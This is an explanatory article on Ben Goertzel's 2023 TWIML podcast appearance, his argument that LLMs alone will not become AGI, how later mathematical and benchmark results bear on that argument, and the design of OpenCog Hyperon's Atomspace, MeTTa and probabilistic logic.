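# Ben Goertzel on the TWIML AI Podcast (2023): "Are Large Language Models a Path to AGI?"

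## The April 2023 interview and its background

"Are Large Language Models a Path to AGI?" is episode 625 of the TWIML AI Podcast, an interview series about machine learning, and was released on 17 April 2023. The host, Sam Charrington, talks for about an hour with Ben Goertzel, an American computer scientist who heads SingularityNET, a decentralized network on which developers build and offer AI services. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle a wide range of tasks and apply what it learns to unfamiliar situations. Large language models (LLMs) are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The title question is whether further work on LLMs would eventually produce AGI or whether AGI needs a different kind of machine, such as those Goertzel has spent most of his career building.

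Charrington launched the podcast in mid-2016 as *This Week in Machine Learning & AI*. About three years later TWIML, the organization that grew out of it, reported more than seven million downloads and described its community as researchers, data scientists, engineers and technically minded business leaders. Writing for the University of California, Irvine, about a January 2023 episode, Murray called the podcast "targeted at experts" and warned newcomers that the conversation might not suit them. Charrington was still making the podcast in 2026, when StationLM's *Sam Charrington* lists episode 773 under 12 August.

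According to the show notes for TWIML's hour-long *Are Large Language Models a Path to AGI?* (2023), Charrington and Goertzel discussed what might happen once AGI exists. They also discussed Goertzel's preference for a decentralized rollout, in which many independent owners would run AGI, much as many run the internet or the Linux operating system. Other topics were his search for a common mathematical framework for neural networks, symbolic logic engines and evolutionary programming, and the limits of LLMs and prospects for combining them with other approaches. The two also talked about using LLMs to generate music and the difficulty of formalizing creativity. The notes also mention OpenCog Hyperon, the open-source AGI framework that Goertzel leads, and Simuli, a company working on hardware for AGI.

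New Savanna's *Another crazy/interesting video about AGI and the future [Goertzel]* (2023) reproduces the YouTube version's chapter marks, which show roughly how much time each topic gets. The discussion of current LLMs, including a chapter on theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people believe and want), runs from just before the ninth minute to about minute 22. The chapter on Hyperon lasts a little over four minutes. The longest chapter, at more than ten minutes, covers the dialogue of Sophia, a humanoid robot whose software team Goertzel once led. Decentralization appears near the top of the show notes, but its chapter starts only at 57:58, and Podknife's *Are Large Language Models a Path to AGI?* (2023) lists the audio at 59:35. The episode has no public transcript, so any detailed account of the arguments rests on Goertzel's other statements, above all Goertzel's *Generative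 AI vs. AGI* (2023), a long paper from that September.

### Neural, symbolic and evolutionary AI

A neural network is a large collection of simple arithmetic units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. An LLM is a neural network that developers train on one task, predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Given "The capital of France is", the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable.

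The standard penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct token. If "Paris" received a probability of 0.6, the penalty is about 0.5; if it received 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. Lowering the average penalty over an enormous body of text makes the weights encode a lot of grammar, fact and style, though nobody enters the facts by hand. To generate text, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. After training, developers usually tune the network to hold a conversation and carry out instructions.

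The LLMs of 2023 used the transformer, a network design developed by Google researchers. Its central operation is attention. For each token, the network computes how relevant each of the other tokens it can access is, and mixes in information from them in proportion. In the sentence "The cup fell off the shelf and broke, so Anna threw it away," a well-trained transformer can draw heavily on "cup" and lightly on "shelf" when it processes "it". Many layers of this operation let the network connect words far apart in the text.

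Symbolic AI works with explicit statements and rules. If a programmer enters "every heron is a bird" and "every bird has feathers", a logic engine can derive that every heron has feathers. Anyone can inspect the derivation, and if the premises are true, the conclusion is too. But somebody has to supply the premises, and a rule such as "birds fly" soon needs a list of exceptions.

Evolutionary program learning searches for a program by trial and variation. Suppose the goal is a formula that turns 1, 2 and 3 into 3, 5 and 7. The search might start with random candidates, including *x* + 2, 2*x* and *x*². It scores each by how far its results are from the targets, discards the worst, and makes altered copies of the rest. Sooner or later an altered copy of 2*x* becomes 2*x* + 1, which fits all three cases. This method can invent a new structure, whereas neural training mostly adjusts numbers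 inside a structure the designer fixed beforehand. It can also waste huge amounts of computing on useless candidates, since most random changes to a program make it worse.

These small cases show why someone would want to combine the three methods. A neural network could suggest which premises or program changes to try, a logic engine could check what follows from them, and an evolutionary search could supply candidates that the other two would have missed. The cases don't show whether the combination works at scale, but in April 2023 Hyperon was a bet that it would.

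### Goertzel and the term AGI

Goertzel holds a doctorate in mathematics from Temple University and has worked on AI since the late 1980s. Between 1989 and 1997 he taught mathematics, computer science and psychology at universities in the United States, New Zealand and Australia, and he later ran AI companies. People often credit him with inventing the term AGI, but in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011) he answers "not quite".

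Around 2002 Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, a software developer and business partner, were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but liked the alternatives less. "Strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using, implied that everyone else's work was weak. The philosopher John Searle had also already used that term for the idea that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

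Goertzel dates the resulting book, Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence*, to 2005. The publisher's record gives 30 November 2006 for the hardcover and 2007 for the copyright, so the book came out somewhat later than the usual date of 2005.

Some years later Goertzel learned that Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, had used the phrase in a 1997 paper about war, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud feared that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would let a state build up its weapons so fast that evenly matched rivals would feel pressure to move first. Gubrud defined AGI by practical use. In the part of the definition quoted on AI Stack Exchange, the test is whether a system can replace human brains in work such as running a factory, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. Goertzel and colleagues, rather than Gubrud, popularized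 the phrase, first through the book and then through a 2006 workshop that grew into an annual conference series. Introducing the workshop's papers in *Advances in artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Wang (2007) conceded that nobody had yet written software with even roughly human-level general intelligence, but thought researchers now had enough tools to plan for it in detail.

Most researchers around these conferences shared an assumption that Goertzel named the "core AGI hypothesis" in 2014. It holds that building a mind with broad scope and a strong ability to generalize is qualitatively different from building a system for a narrow set of tasks. If that is right, many improvements to narrow systems may not add up to AGI. The hypothesis matters for the episode because LLMs challenge it. Engineers trained them on a single narrow task, and they turned out to be useful for many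 others.

AGI researchers have never agreed on a definition of AGI. Goertzel does not see this as much of an obstacle and points out that biologists study viruses without an agreed definition of life. But the lack of a definition makes the question in the episode's title harder to answer, because two people can watch the same system work and disagree about whether it is AGI.

Goertzel's later projects grew out of the same program. OpenCog, which began in 2008, is an open-source framework for AGI research, and Hyperon is its successor. According to TWIML's *Ben Goertzel*, he heads the foundations behind OpenCog and SingularityNET, as well as the AGI Society, which organizes the conferences, and he has served as chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, the company that makes Sophia. As the head of a competing project, he has a professional stake in whether LLMs can lead to AGI. If they were enough,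 there would be much less reason to fund or join Hyperon. His criticisms of LLMs can still be correct, and many are specific enough for other people to test.

### The argument over GPT-4

OpenAI announced GPT-4, then its most capable model, on 14 March 2023, less than five weeks before the episode. Capelouto (2023), in *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that ‘surpasses ChatGPT’*, reported that it accepted images as well as text and scored higher than the existing ChatGPT on tests such as the bar exam and the Biology Olympiad. In a passage that Willison (2023) quoted on the day of the announcement, OpenAI was more guarded than much of the coverage, claiming human-level performance on various professional and academic benchmarks but describing the model as "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios".

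Microsoft researchers who had tested GPT-4 before its release put the phrase "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" in the title of their paper. Goertzel called the title controversial. He thought "sparks" stopped short of claiming that GPT-4 was an AGI but was still a bolder statement than was usual in the research literature. He also noted that the researchers had early access because Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI.

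The best-known dissent predated GPT-4. On 4 February 2023, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked at Meta, posted a thread known by its first line, *On the highway towards Human-Level AI, Large Language Model is an off-ramp* (2023). People repeated that line for years but mostly left out the rest of the thread. In upcarta's copy, LeCun goes on to say that the off-ramp is the model that merely predicts one word after another, which in his view can neither reason nor plan. He writes that transformers trained on large amounts of unlabeled data are "clearly a component of the solution", inside a larger system that can reason and plan. The thread links to his proposed design for that system.

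LeCun, the most quoted opponent of LLMs, and Goertzel, the head of Hyperon, both expected to keep the transformer but wanted another system to control it. For that role, LeCun favored networks that learn to predict how the world will respond to an action, while Goertzel wanted a shared store of knowledge that neural, symbolic and evolutionary methods could all work on.

LeCun has not changed his position since. In a January 2026 interview that New Savanna (2026) excerpted, LeCun, by then head of a new start-up, still said that LLMs "are not a path to superintelligence or even human-level intelligence", and he complained that the whole industry had fallen for them. NYU's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026) summarizes the same interview as a warning of a dead end. The interview shows how firmly he holds the view, but it is not evidence about what the models of 2026 can do.

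### Goertzel's short answer

Goertzel's answer to the title question, as he set it out later in 2023, is that LLMs can be a useful part of an AGI but will not become one by themselves. In July, on SuperDataScience's *The (Short) Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), he estimated that AGI was three to seven years away. He saw the success of LLMs as a sign that the field was speeding up, even though he thought they were the wrong thing to place at the center of an AGI.

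Goertzel locates the real disagreement in which component should be the hub of the system. On The Jim Rutt Show's *Ben Goertzel on Generative AI vs. AGI*, recorded that November, he observed that OpenAI was already building hybrids, in which a language model calls on an image generator or on Wolfram Alpha, a system for exact calculation. Hardly anyone was proposing an LLM alone. OpenAI made LLMs the hub and attached tools to them. In Hyperon, the hub is the shared knowledge store, and an LLM may sit at the edge and feed it. Goertzel expected OpenAI's arrangement to stop short of human-level AGI. He thought Hyperon's might get there sooner than a design without LLMs, and he remarked that such a fine-grained position tended to annoy both camps.

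In the September paper he made this claim more exact by defining two terms. "Human-capable AGI" means a system at least as able as people in every major dimension of human intelligence. Goertzel preferred it to "human-level" because computers already far outdo people at some mental tasks, such as multiplying large numbers, and a real AGI would probably be similarly uneven. A system could surpass every living mathematician and still fall short of the definition because of a weakness in another area. LLM-centered systems include chatbots, tuned versions of them, and hybrids in which the LLM handles most of the task and directs the other parts. Goertzel's thesis is that these systems will not reach human-capable AGI "in practical terms given realizable amounts of compute resources".

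The qualification about computing power makes this a claim about engineering, and a milder one than the flat "never" he gave Rutt two months later. His definition also excludes future descendants of LLMs with "radically novel" elements. His examples are training a transformer jointly with a large graph of linked facts and replacing backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how each weight should change. Goertzel admitted that the boundary was loose but thought no borderline systems existed yet to cause trouble. An ordinary LLM that reached human-capable AGI through more training and better tools would refute the thesis, but a system that got there after a deep change to its architecture would not, and Goertzel did not say how deep the change would have to be.

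## Why Goertzel thought language models would fall short, and what later models did

GPT-4 didn't fit well into the old division between narrow and general AI. The same model could write a program, draft an advertisement and give reasonable advice about a friend's love affair. It could even handle invented dilemmas about aliens whose customs differ from ours. In the September 2023 paper, Goertzel still classed LLMs as narrow. He argued that they don't look narrow because they can do a wider range of things than any one person can. He called them "closed-scope" systems.

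In Goertzel's view, an LLM can perform many of the tasks that people have demonstrated on the internet, but it can't apply what it has learned to very different situations. It is also limited to what people knew when engineers collected its training text. People keep learning to do new things, which is why the internet is full of tasks that nobody could have performed a hundred years ago.

The idea is hard to test. The internet contains many examples of people proving theorems, so it isn't clear whether a new theorem would fall inside or outside the closed scope. Goertzel also admitted that LLMs had already exceeded expectations. He wrote that researchers never had a principled argument that such models couldn't get as far as GPT-4, only intuitions that proved too pessimistic.

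### What GPT-4 got wrong in 2023

Goertzel attributed many of the failures to a weak world model. A world model is an internal representation whose parts correspond to the parts of a real situation. He granted that transformers can learn one. Researchers trained a transformer called OthelloGPT on the moves of Othello games without describing the board to it, and found that they could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. But an Othello board is tiny, and the training games cover it thoroughly. Goertzel suspected that ChatGPT had only fragments of a model of the larger world, inconsistent with one another. On StepGame, a set of puzzles about where objects lie relative to each other, ChatGPT answered fewer than half correctly.

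Results on theory of mind depended heavily on the test. Michal Kosinski had given GPT-3.5 stories such as one about Sam, who finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and can't see inside. The right answer is that Sam expects chocolate. The model solved 92% of these false-belief tasks, about as many as a nine-year-old. But many similar puzzles are online, and the model may have matched their pattern. When Sap and colleagues used a broader test, ToMi, even GPT-4 answered only 60% of the questions about mental states correctly.

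University-level science was harder still. On the SciBench problem set, the best systems of 2023 scored no more than 36%, even with plugins. Some mistakes on easier material were strange. Goertzel takes one example from an analysis by Lim, a school competition problem about an unknown whole number *n*. The smallest number that both *n* and 18 divide is 180, the largest that divides both *n* and 45 is 15, and the solver has to add up the digits of *n*. (The number is 60, so the answer is 6.) ChatGPT chose a sound method and wrote a correct first equation, but then concluded that the greatest common divisor of *n* and 18 was 5, which doesn't divide 18.

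Yet some results in the same paper suggested that fairly simple additions could help a lot. On MATH, a standard set of math problems, accuracy rose from 54% to 84% when researchers had the model write a program to check its answer. In June 2023 the logician Selmer Bringsjord presented a problem that GPT-4 could not solve: find an integer *n* such that, if *n* is prime, every positive integer is prime. Any non-prime integer works, because a false premise implies anything. By September, GPT-4 with a code plugin was answering correctly.

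Goertzel's other complaints concerned memory and goals. ChatGPT kept no lifelong record of events to guide its later behavior, and its goals came from the user. AutoGPT, a program that prompted GPT-4 to plan a task and then carry out each step, added simple versions of both, but he thought them far too crude. A person's goals develop from their experiences and change throughout their life, and he doubted that adding a memory store to an LLM would produce anything similar.

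### Errors that compound

Goertzel's most general argument concerned long chains of reasoning. If a model slips plausible nonsense into one step, whatever depends on that step is probably useless, so the risk grows with the length of the chain. He gave no figures, but the arithmetic is simple. Suppose that a model gets each step right 95% of the time and that the steps are independent. The chance of twenty correct steps in a row is

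0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

For 200 steps, the chance is roughly 1 in 28,500. This is why Goertzel thought developers could reduce the nonsense enough to satisfy ordinary users and still have a system that was no good for research.

Now add a checker that catches 90% of wrong steps and never rejects a right one, and let the model try again after each rejection. On any attempt, the model produces a correct step with probability 0.95. It produces a wrong step that gets past the checker with probability 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. The checker rejects the remaining 4.5% of attempts, and the model repeats them. The chance that an accepted step is correct is therefore

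0.95 / (0.95 + 0.005) ≈ 0.9948,

and the chance that all twenty are correct is 0.9948²⁰ ≈ 0.90. The model itself is no more accurate than before. The assumption that failed is that a wrong step, once made, stays in the chain.

The retries matter as much as the checker. A system that stopped at the first rejected step would still finish a correct chain only 36% of the time, and it would give up in about 60% of cases. Retrying works only if the model can eventually find the right step, and Goertzel warned that when developers reduce a model's nonsense, they may often find that it has nothing sensible to put in its place. But with a perfect checker, even a model that is right one time in twenty can succeed. It needs twenty attempts per step on average, so the problem becomes the amount of computation required rather than reliability.

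In 2023 LLMs were bad at this kind of search. Goertzel cited experiments in which GPT-3 could usually make a valid individual deduction but did not systematically explore the alternatives when there were several. He thought GPT-4 was only moderately better. He also reported a result by Schuurmans that an existing language model with an external memory can simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any algorithm, without any change to the model's weights. That removes one theoretical objection, so the remaining question was whether such a system could do useful reasoning with a tolerable amount of computation.

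### Banality and the likeliest continuation

Goertzel tested language models' creativity mostly through his own hobbies. For Desdemona's Dream, a rock band fronted by a robot, he generated lyrics with transformers trained on Philip K. Dick and on his own writing. He preferred the results to GPT-4's "beat" poems, which kept using tidy stanzas even after he had asked for none. A small model seemed able to beat a large one for a particular artistic purpose, though he still considered its lyrics imitation. He and his colleagues also tried LLMs as music search engines. When they asked Meta's Llama for modern classical music with unusual time signatures, it recommended five pieces by Steve Reich. When they added "not by the great Steve Reich" to the request, two of the next five were still by Reich. GPT-4 behaved similarly. They eventually got better results by having an LLM translate each request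 into tags for a conventional search engine.

Goertzel blamed both clichés and invented facts on training models to predict the most likely continuation. This training doesn't directly reward sentences for being true or interesting, and the most likely poem about failure resembles many others. His explanation is plausible for the training he described, but it applies less well when developers also reward a model for reaching some other goal. Correct proofs are easy to reward because a program can check them, but it is much harder to specify what counts as a good song. Goertzel acknowledged that his own trials were informal, and they covered only a few models and a few requests.

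### Mathematics in 2026

Goertzel made one forecast that later events could test fairly directly. He found it "very intuitively clear" that no variation on transformers would reach human level in complex multi-step reasoning, by which he meant roughly the level of PhD research. He added that nobody yet knew exactly how far transformers could go. Two months later, according to The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 211*, he said it wouldn't surprise him if GPT-6 could write an average master's thesis in science.

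He based that estimate partly on an experiment. He and a friend, Greg Meredith, had invented a way of taking directional derivatives of data structures, and he asked GPT-4 to work out the calculus that followed. It did much of the routine development well, but it proposed a poor definition of the second derivative and didn't identify the problem until Goertzel explained it. He concluded that an LLM could do the routine work of advanced mathematics if a person supplied the original idea and some judgment along the way.

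The crank has since turned out to be very powerful. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He developed it with the company's Claude model over about six weeks. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that the proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. The organizations behind Lean and its mathematics library certified it the next day. Aaronson (2026) used a dismissive name for LLMs in his title, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, and had to add a note explaining that he was joking.

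The checker was important because the proof was so long. If each of the 17 million lines had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong and nothing caught the errors, the chance that every line was correct would be about 1 in 24 million. Goertzel was right that an unchecked chain of this length would almost certainly fail, but he underestimated what an LLM could do with a program that rejected every invalid step.

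It is difficult to dismiss this result as AI picking off a famous problem that happened to suit it, as skeptics could have done with some earlier successes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, pointed out that people had been naming the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign for decades, in a comment quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Within days, Anthropic and OpenAI also separately released Lean-checked proofs that two major classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, differ, which settled a conjecture from 1979.

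It is fair to question how much of this the machines did on their own, since Alpöge, an expert, chose the problem and guided the approach. In another November project, on formulating particle physics on a grid, the physicist Nathaniel Craig supplied a strategy and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the detailed proof work. Both cases resemble Goertzel's experiment with Meredith, on a much larger scale. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) describes a case in which machines did both the proving and the checking. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. According to the company, an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proof, and Astra then formalized and verified it.

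It is less clear how much conceptual invention the Riemann proof involved. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) describes it as almost unreadable. Alpöge later admitted that he had inflated its length for fun and that most of it was probably unnecessary. Luke Sernau and collaborators have since produced a version of about 76,000 lines. Until mathematicians can extract the main ideas, they can't say whether Claude found a new concept or a very long route through known ones. But Goertzel's forecast was about multi-step reasoning, and a correct proof of this theorem is well beyond the level of an ordinary PhD. His intuition about systems built around LLMs was wrong in mathematics.

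### Work without a proof checker

Goertzel had also named economics and philosophy as fields that need long reasoning. Lean's community could settle the status of the Riemann proof in a day, but neither field has an equivalent of Lean. Physics has the same difficulty, because no program can check whether a theory of gravity describes the world. In November 2026 Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a Stanford physicist who also works for OpenAI, posted an 83-page preprint proposing a way to reconcile general relativity with quantum theory, for empty space. He had worked on it with GPT-6 Astra across roughly 400 million tokens. VentureBeat describes the preprint as unverified and actively contested.

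In an interview recorded after the release of GPT-5 (Digital Disruption's *Godfather of AGI on Why Big Tech Innovation Is Over*), Goertzel said that a system trained separately in 95% of human jobs could be enormously valuable without being an AGI. He wanted to see it make leaps beyond its training about as well as people do. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes any benchmark of familiar work a weak test of his view.

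Research is a better one, and the evidence there favors him more. VentureBeat surveyed November's results and concluded that human researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and have to interpret the machines' output. Craig called the particle-physics result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice", and major questions about it remain open. Goertzel found much the same division of labor with GPT-4 in 2023, although models now do far more of the work.

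Where no program can check the work, a person or another model has to, and the result depends heavily on how many errors they catch. In the earlier example, if the checker catches only 20% of wrong steps instead of 90%, the chance of getting all twenty steps right falls from 90% to about 44%, only slightly better than with no checker.

GPT-6 Astra, however, did well on a test of adapting to new situations. After its release in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. The AGI Society compared the model's published results with the tests researchers have proposed for general intelligence. Goertzel leads the society, so it is not a neutral judge, but the scores come from other organizations.

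On ARC-AGI-3, a system must explore an unfamiliar environment and work out the goal and the rules without written instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. It also needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. These results are hard to reconcile with a strict version of the closed-scope claim. Goertzel could still object that the environments are small, as he did with OthelloGPT, but they were new to Astra, whereas OthelloGPT had seen a huge number of games on the same board. The gap between the two scores supports his emphasis on memory, though preserving the model's reasoning was a simpler fix than he had expected.

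Astra's other results were uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The society noted that there is no generally accepted test for AGI, and that ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, does not regard a near-perfect score as proof of it. Astra's results fall short of human-capable AGI, which allows no major weakness, so Goertzel's overall thesis has held up longer than his forecast about reasoning.

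### Are these still the LLMs Goertzel meant?

Goertzel has a possible defense against the mathematical results. On Digital Disruption, he said that the top LLMs were no longer just LLMs. Developers had connected them to formal verifiers for mathematics, Python interpreters that report bugs, and databases for retrieving earlier information. He described the result as a complex neural-symbolic architecture behind a single interface. If so, the successes of 2026 might support hybrid AI without weakening his criticism of LLMs.

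The 2023 paper makes that defense hard to sustain. Its definition of an LLM-centered system already covers hybrids that the LLM directs. Goertzel also listed the improvements he expected from the big companies in the next few years, including external long-term memory, continual updating of the weights and better planning with outside tools. He classed all of them as incremental. A proof checker such as Lean fits easily into that list, since it adds reliability but relies on something else to propose the proof.

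Large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, is a slightly better candidate for a real break from the LLMs Goertzel discussed. His explanation of why they were banal and poor at invention depended on their being trained to predict text, and reinforcement learning changes that goal. Still, he knew that developers had used reinforcement learning to turn GPT-4 into a chatbot, and he counted that chatbot as an LLM-centered system. Using more of the same technique isn't obviously the "radically novel" change that his definition excludes. He left open what would happen if developers trained an LLM on several kinds of reward over different timescales.

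The defense is stronger where outsiders can't check it. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was delighted that the model built explicit symbolic descriptions of the ARC-AGI-3 environments, because he had campaigned for such methods for nearly a decade. He also complained that little was known about how the model worked. An LLM that writes symbols in its working notes is still an LLM. If OpenAI had made one of the deep changes that Goertzel's definition excludes, the system's successes would not count against him. Frontier companies disclose too little about their architectures for outsiders to rule this out, but the known additions are ones his definition already included.

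Goertzel has become more impressed with LLMs without changing his mind about their role. In October 2024 he published a post on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, titled "GPT o1 -- A Big Step, But Not Exactly Towards AGI", followed the next day by "GPT o1 Does Not Know What It's Doing". By the time of the Digital Disruption interview, he was using LLMs to write test programs and estimated that they made prototyping his research ideas 20 to 50 times faster. He called them useful assistants that were not remotely AGI. He sounded less dismissive in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026), written that September. He recalled that people in his field had always expected public alarm once the technology came close enough to human-level generality, and added, "Well, here we are."

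## OpenCog Hyperon, the alternative Goertzel proposed

Goertzel was building AGI systems long before LLMs. In the late 1990s he worked on Webmind, a population of software agents meant to spread across the internet. Its successor, the Novamente Cognition Engine, stored its knowledge in one central graph, and in 2008 the team released large parts of it as OpenCog. By about 2020 OpenCog was too slow and awkward for what its developers wanted. Two of them, Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov, had connected it to Torch, a neural network library, but OpenCog couldn't keep up with the networks. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes the replacement, which the team designed almost from scratch.

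### The Atomspace and MeTTa

Hyperon is built around the Atomspace, a store of knowledge that every part of the system can read and change. Links in an ordinary graph, such as a map of who knows whom, join items in pairs, but a link in the Atomspace can join any number of items or other links. Hyperon's developers call both items and links "atoms". To store "Anna believes that Ben lent Carla a book", a programmer makes one link for the loan, joining Ben, Carla and the book, and another that joins Anna to the whole loan. An existing graph database could store the same sentence using extra nodes, but Potapov thought its search procedures would work poorly with them, so the team wrote its own store.

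Programs are also stored in the Atomspace. They are written in MeTTa, which works mainly by matching patterns. A query is an expression with gaps, and the interpreter looks for stored expressions that can fill the gaps without contradiction. Stored expressions can also have gaps, which is how MeTTa represents general rules.

In one of the 2023 paper's examples, the program defines anything that croaks and eats flies as a frog, and any frog as green. It also records that Fritz croaks and eats flies. If a user asks whether Fritz is green, the interpreter returns "True". If the user asks for something green, the interpreter runs the same definitions backwards and returns Fritz. If the user asks whether Sam is green, the interpreter returns the two unsettled conditions, that Sam croaks and that he eats flies, rather than "False", because the program contains no facts about him.

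MeTTa also has commands for adding and removing atoms. Since a program consists of atoms, it can replace its own rules while it runs, and Goertzel hopes that a mature system would use this to improve its own reasoning. The language's flexibility can also make programs hard to read. Adam Vandervorst, one of MeTTa's developers, showed that changing a few names, as the language allows, turns an ordinary definition of "the next number" into `(If (Has $money) (make $money))`. The computer treats the two versions alike, but a person reading the second could not guess what it does.

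### A small example

Suppose that a program stores three facts about cafés and then runs a query:

```
(cafe Luna station)
(cafe Rosa station)
(cafe Orso harbor)
!(match &self (cafe $x station) $x)
```

The exclamation mark makes the interpreter evaluate the last line immediately instead of storing it, and `&self` is the Atomspace that contains the program. `$x` is the gap in the pattern. Two stored facts fit the pattern, so the query returns Luna and Rosa.

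Nothing here says whether Luna sells breakfast. Hyperon's method for such questions is Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), which attaches probabilities to logical statements. Let A be cafés at the station, B cafés that open early, and C cafés that sell breakfast. Suppose that 80% of station cafés open early and 90% of early openers sell breakfast. Across the whole town, 20% of cafés open early and 30% sell breakfast. PLN's deduction rule estimates the share of station cafés that sell breakfast:

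s_AC = s_AB·s_BC + (1 − s_AB)(s_C − s_B·s_BC)/(1 − s_B).

Here s_AB is the proportion of A that is also B, and s_B is the proportion of all cafés that are B. The first term, for the station cafés that open early, is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

The second term covers the cafés that open late. In the whole town, 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of cafés open early and sell breakfast, which leaves 12% that open late and sell breakfast. Late openers make up 80% of the town's cafés, so 0.12/0.8 = 15% of them sell breakfast. The second term is therefore 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, and the total is 0.75.

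The formula follows from probability theory on the assumption that, once it is known whether a café opens early, being at the station doesn't affect its chance of selling breakfast. That assumption could easily be wrong. If the town has 1,000 cafés, 50 of them at the station, the same percentages are compatible with anything from 40% to 100% of the station cafés selling breakfast. The figure would be low if the station were full of kiosks that open early but sell only coffee. PLN makes the assumption explicit, which an LLM's guess would not, but a long chain of deductions adds a new assumption at every step, so errors can build up in a logic engine too.

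### Cognitive synergy

PLN is one of several methods that share the Atomspace. Evolutionary learning searches for useful new pieces of the graph. Concept blending combines parts of old concepts into a new one. Pattern mining looks for structures that recur. Attention spreading gives each atom a short-term and a long-term importance and transfers both between atoms. The atoms with enough short-term importance serve as working memory.

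"Cognitive synergy" is the claim that when one of these methods gets stuck, another can help. The system translates the first method's partial result into a form the second can use. Logical reasoning usually gets stuck because there are too many choices. If ten deductions are possible at every step, there are ten billion chains of ten steps. If attention spreading reduces the ten options to the three most relevant, about 59,000 chains remain, which a computer can search easily. But if it discards the right option at any step, the search can't succeed.

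Two features of the design are meant to make this cooperation possible. The first is the common store, which makes a concept created by evolutionary learning immediately available to PLN, without file conversion. The second is mathematical and is part of the common framework that Goertzel and Charrington discussed in the episode. In papers from 2020 and 2021, Goertzel argued that all the main algorithms are approximately forms of "folding" and "unfolding". Folding reduces a structure to a result, as when a program adds up a list. Unfolding grows a structure from a starting point, as when a chess program generates the possible moves. If engineers made these two operations fast on the Atomspace's kind of graph, logic, evolution and attention would all speed up.

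A common format lets the methods exchange results but doesn't ensure that the results will be useful. Goertzel and colleagues reproduce tables from a 2014 book that describe how the methods in each pair might help each other. When inference stalls, for instance, procedure learning might find new patterns in the concepts involved, provided there is enough data. Some pairs have the entry "no significant direct synergy". The team describes the rest as synergies it suspects are critical, so they are hypotheses about what a large Hyperon system would do.

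Hyperon's developers say that choosing the next deduction has always been the biggest challenge for PLN and every other logical reasoner. They plan to have the system solve easy problems, search the records for sequences of steps that worked, and use those on slightly harder problems. They concede that this would need considerable scale to succeed.

### Where a language model fits

Goertzel proposed to connect an LLM to Hyperon through a "Neural Space", which other parts of the system could query as if it were another Atomspace. Software would translate between English and MeTTa. If someone asked where to get breakfast near the station, the LLM would help turn the question into a pattern, the Atomspace and PLN would return Luna and Rosa with a probability of 0.75, and the LLM would word the reply. A MeTTa program that lacked an everyday fact could also query the LLM and store the answer as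 atoms.

He also suggested a training loop. The system would translate text generated by the LLM into logic, reason from it, translate the conclusions back into English, add them to the text used to retrain the LLM, and repeat the process. The loop depends heavily on accurate translation. If the software translates "most" as "all", PLN can draw valid conclusions from the wrong premise, and retraining then passes the error on to the LLM.

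*About MeTTaMotto* describes a software library that already covers the simpler part of this design. The library lets programmers write prompts and chain calls to LLMs inside MeTTa scripts.

An LLM-centered system can use many of the same parts as Hyperon, but it differs in where it stores its representation of the situation and which component controls what happens next. Potapov illustrated the difference with a chatbot asked to play chess on two boards at once and move the same type of piece on both each turn. It can call MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, but Potapov argued that the chatbot couldn't coordinate the two games because it would have no representation of the position on either board. In Hyperon, both positions would be in the Atomspace, where the planner, the chess program and the LLM could all access them.

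This fairly described a chatbot that passes a request to a plugin and waits for the result. It is a weaker argument against later agents, which can write down both positions, reread them before each move and reject suggestions that don't fit the user's rule. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect run on ARC-AGI-3 suggests a fairly simple memory can be enough for this.

Mathematics is also an awkward case for Hyperon. Zar Goertzel, a co-author who works on automated theorem proving, expected a hybrid to translate an informal proof sketch into formal logic so that a symbolic engine could complete the details. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude completed in November 2026 did combine an LLM with formal logic, but the LLM was the hub, and the formal system, Lean, checked its work.

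### Simuli and the problem of scattered memory

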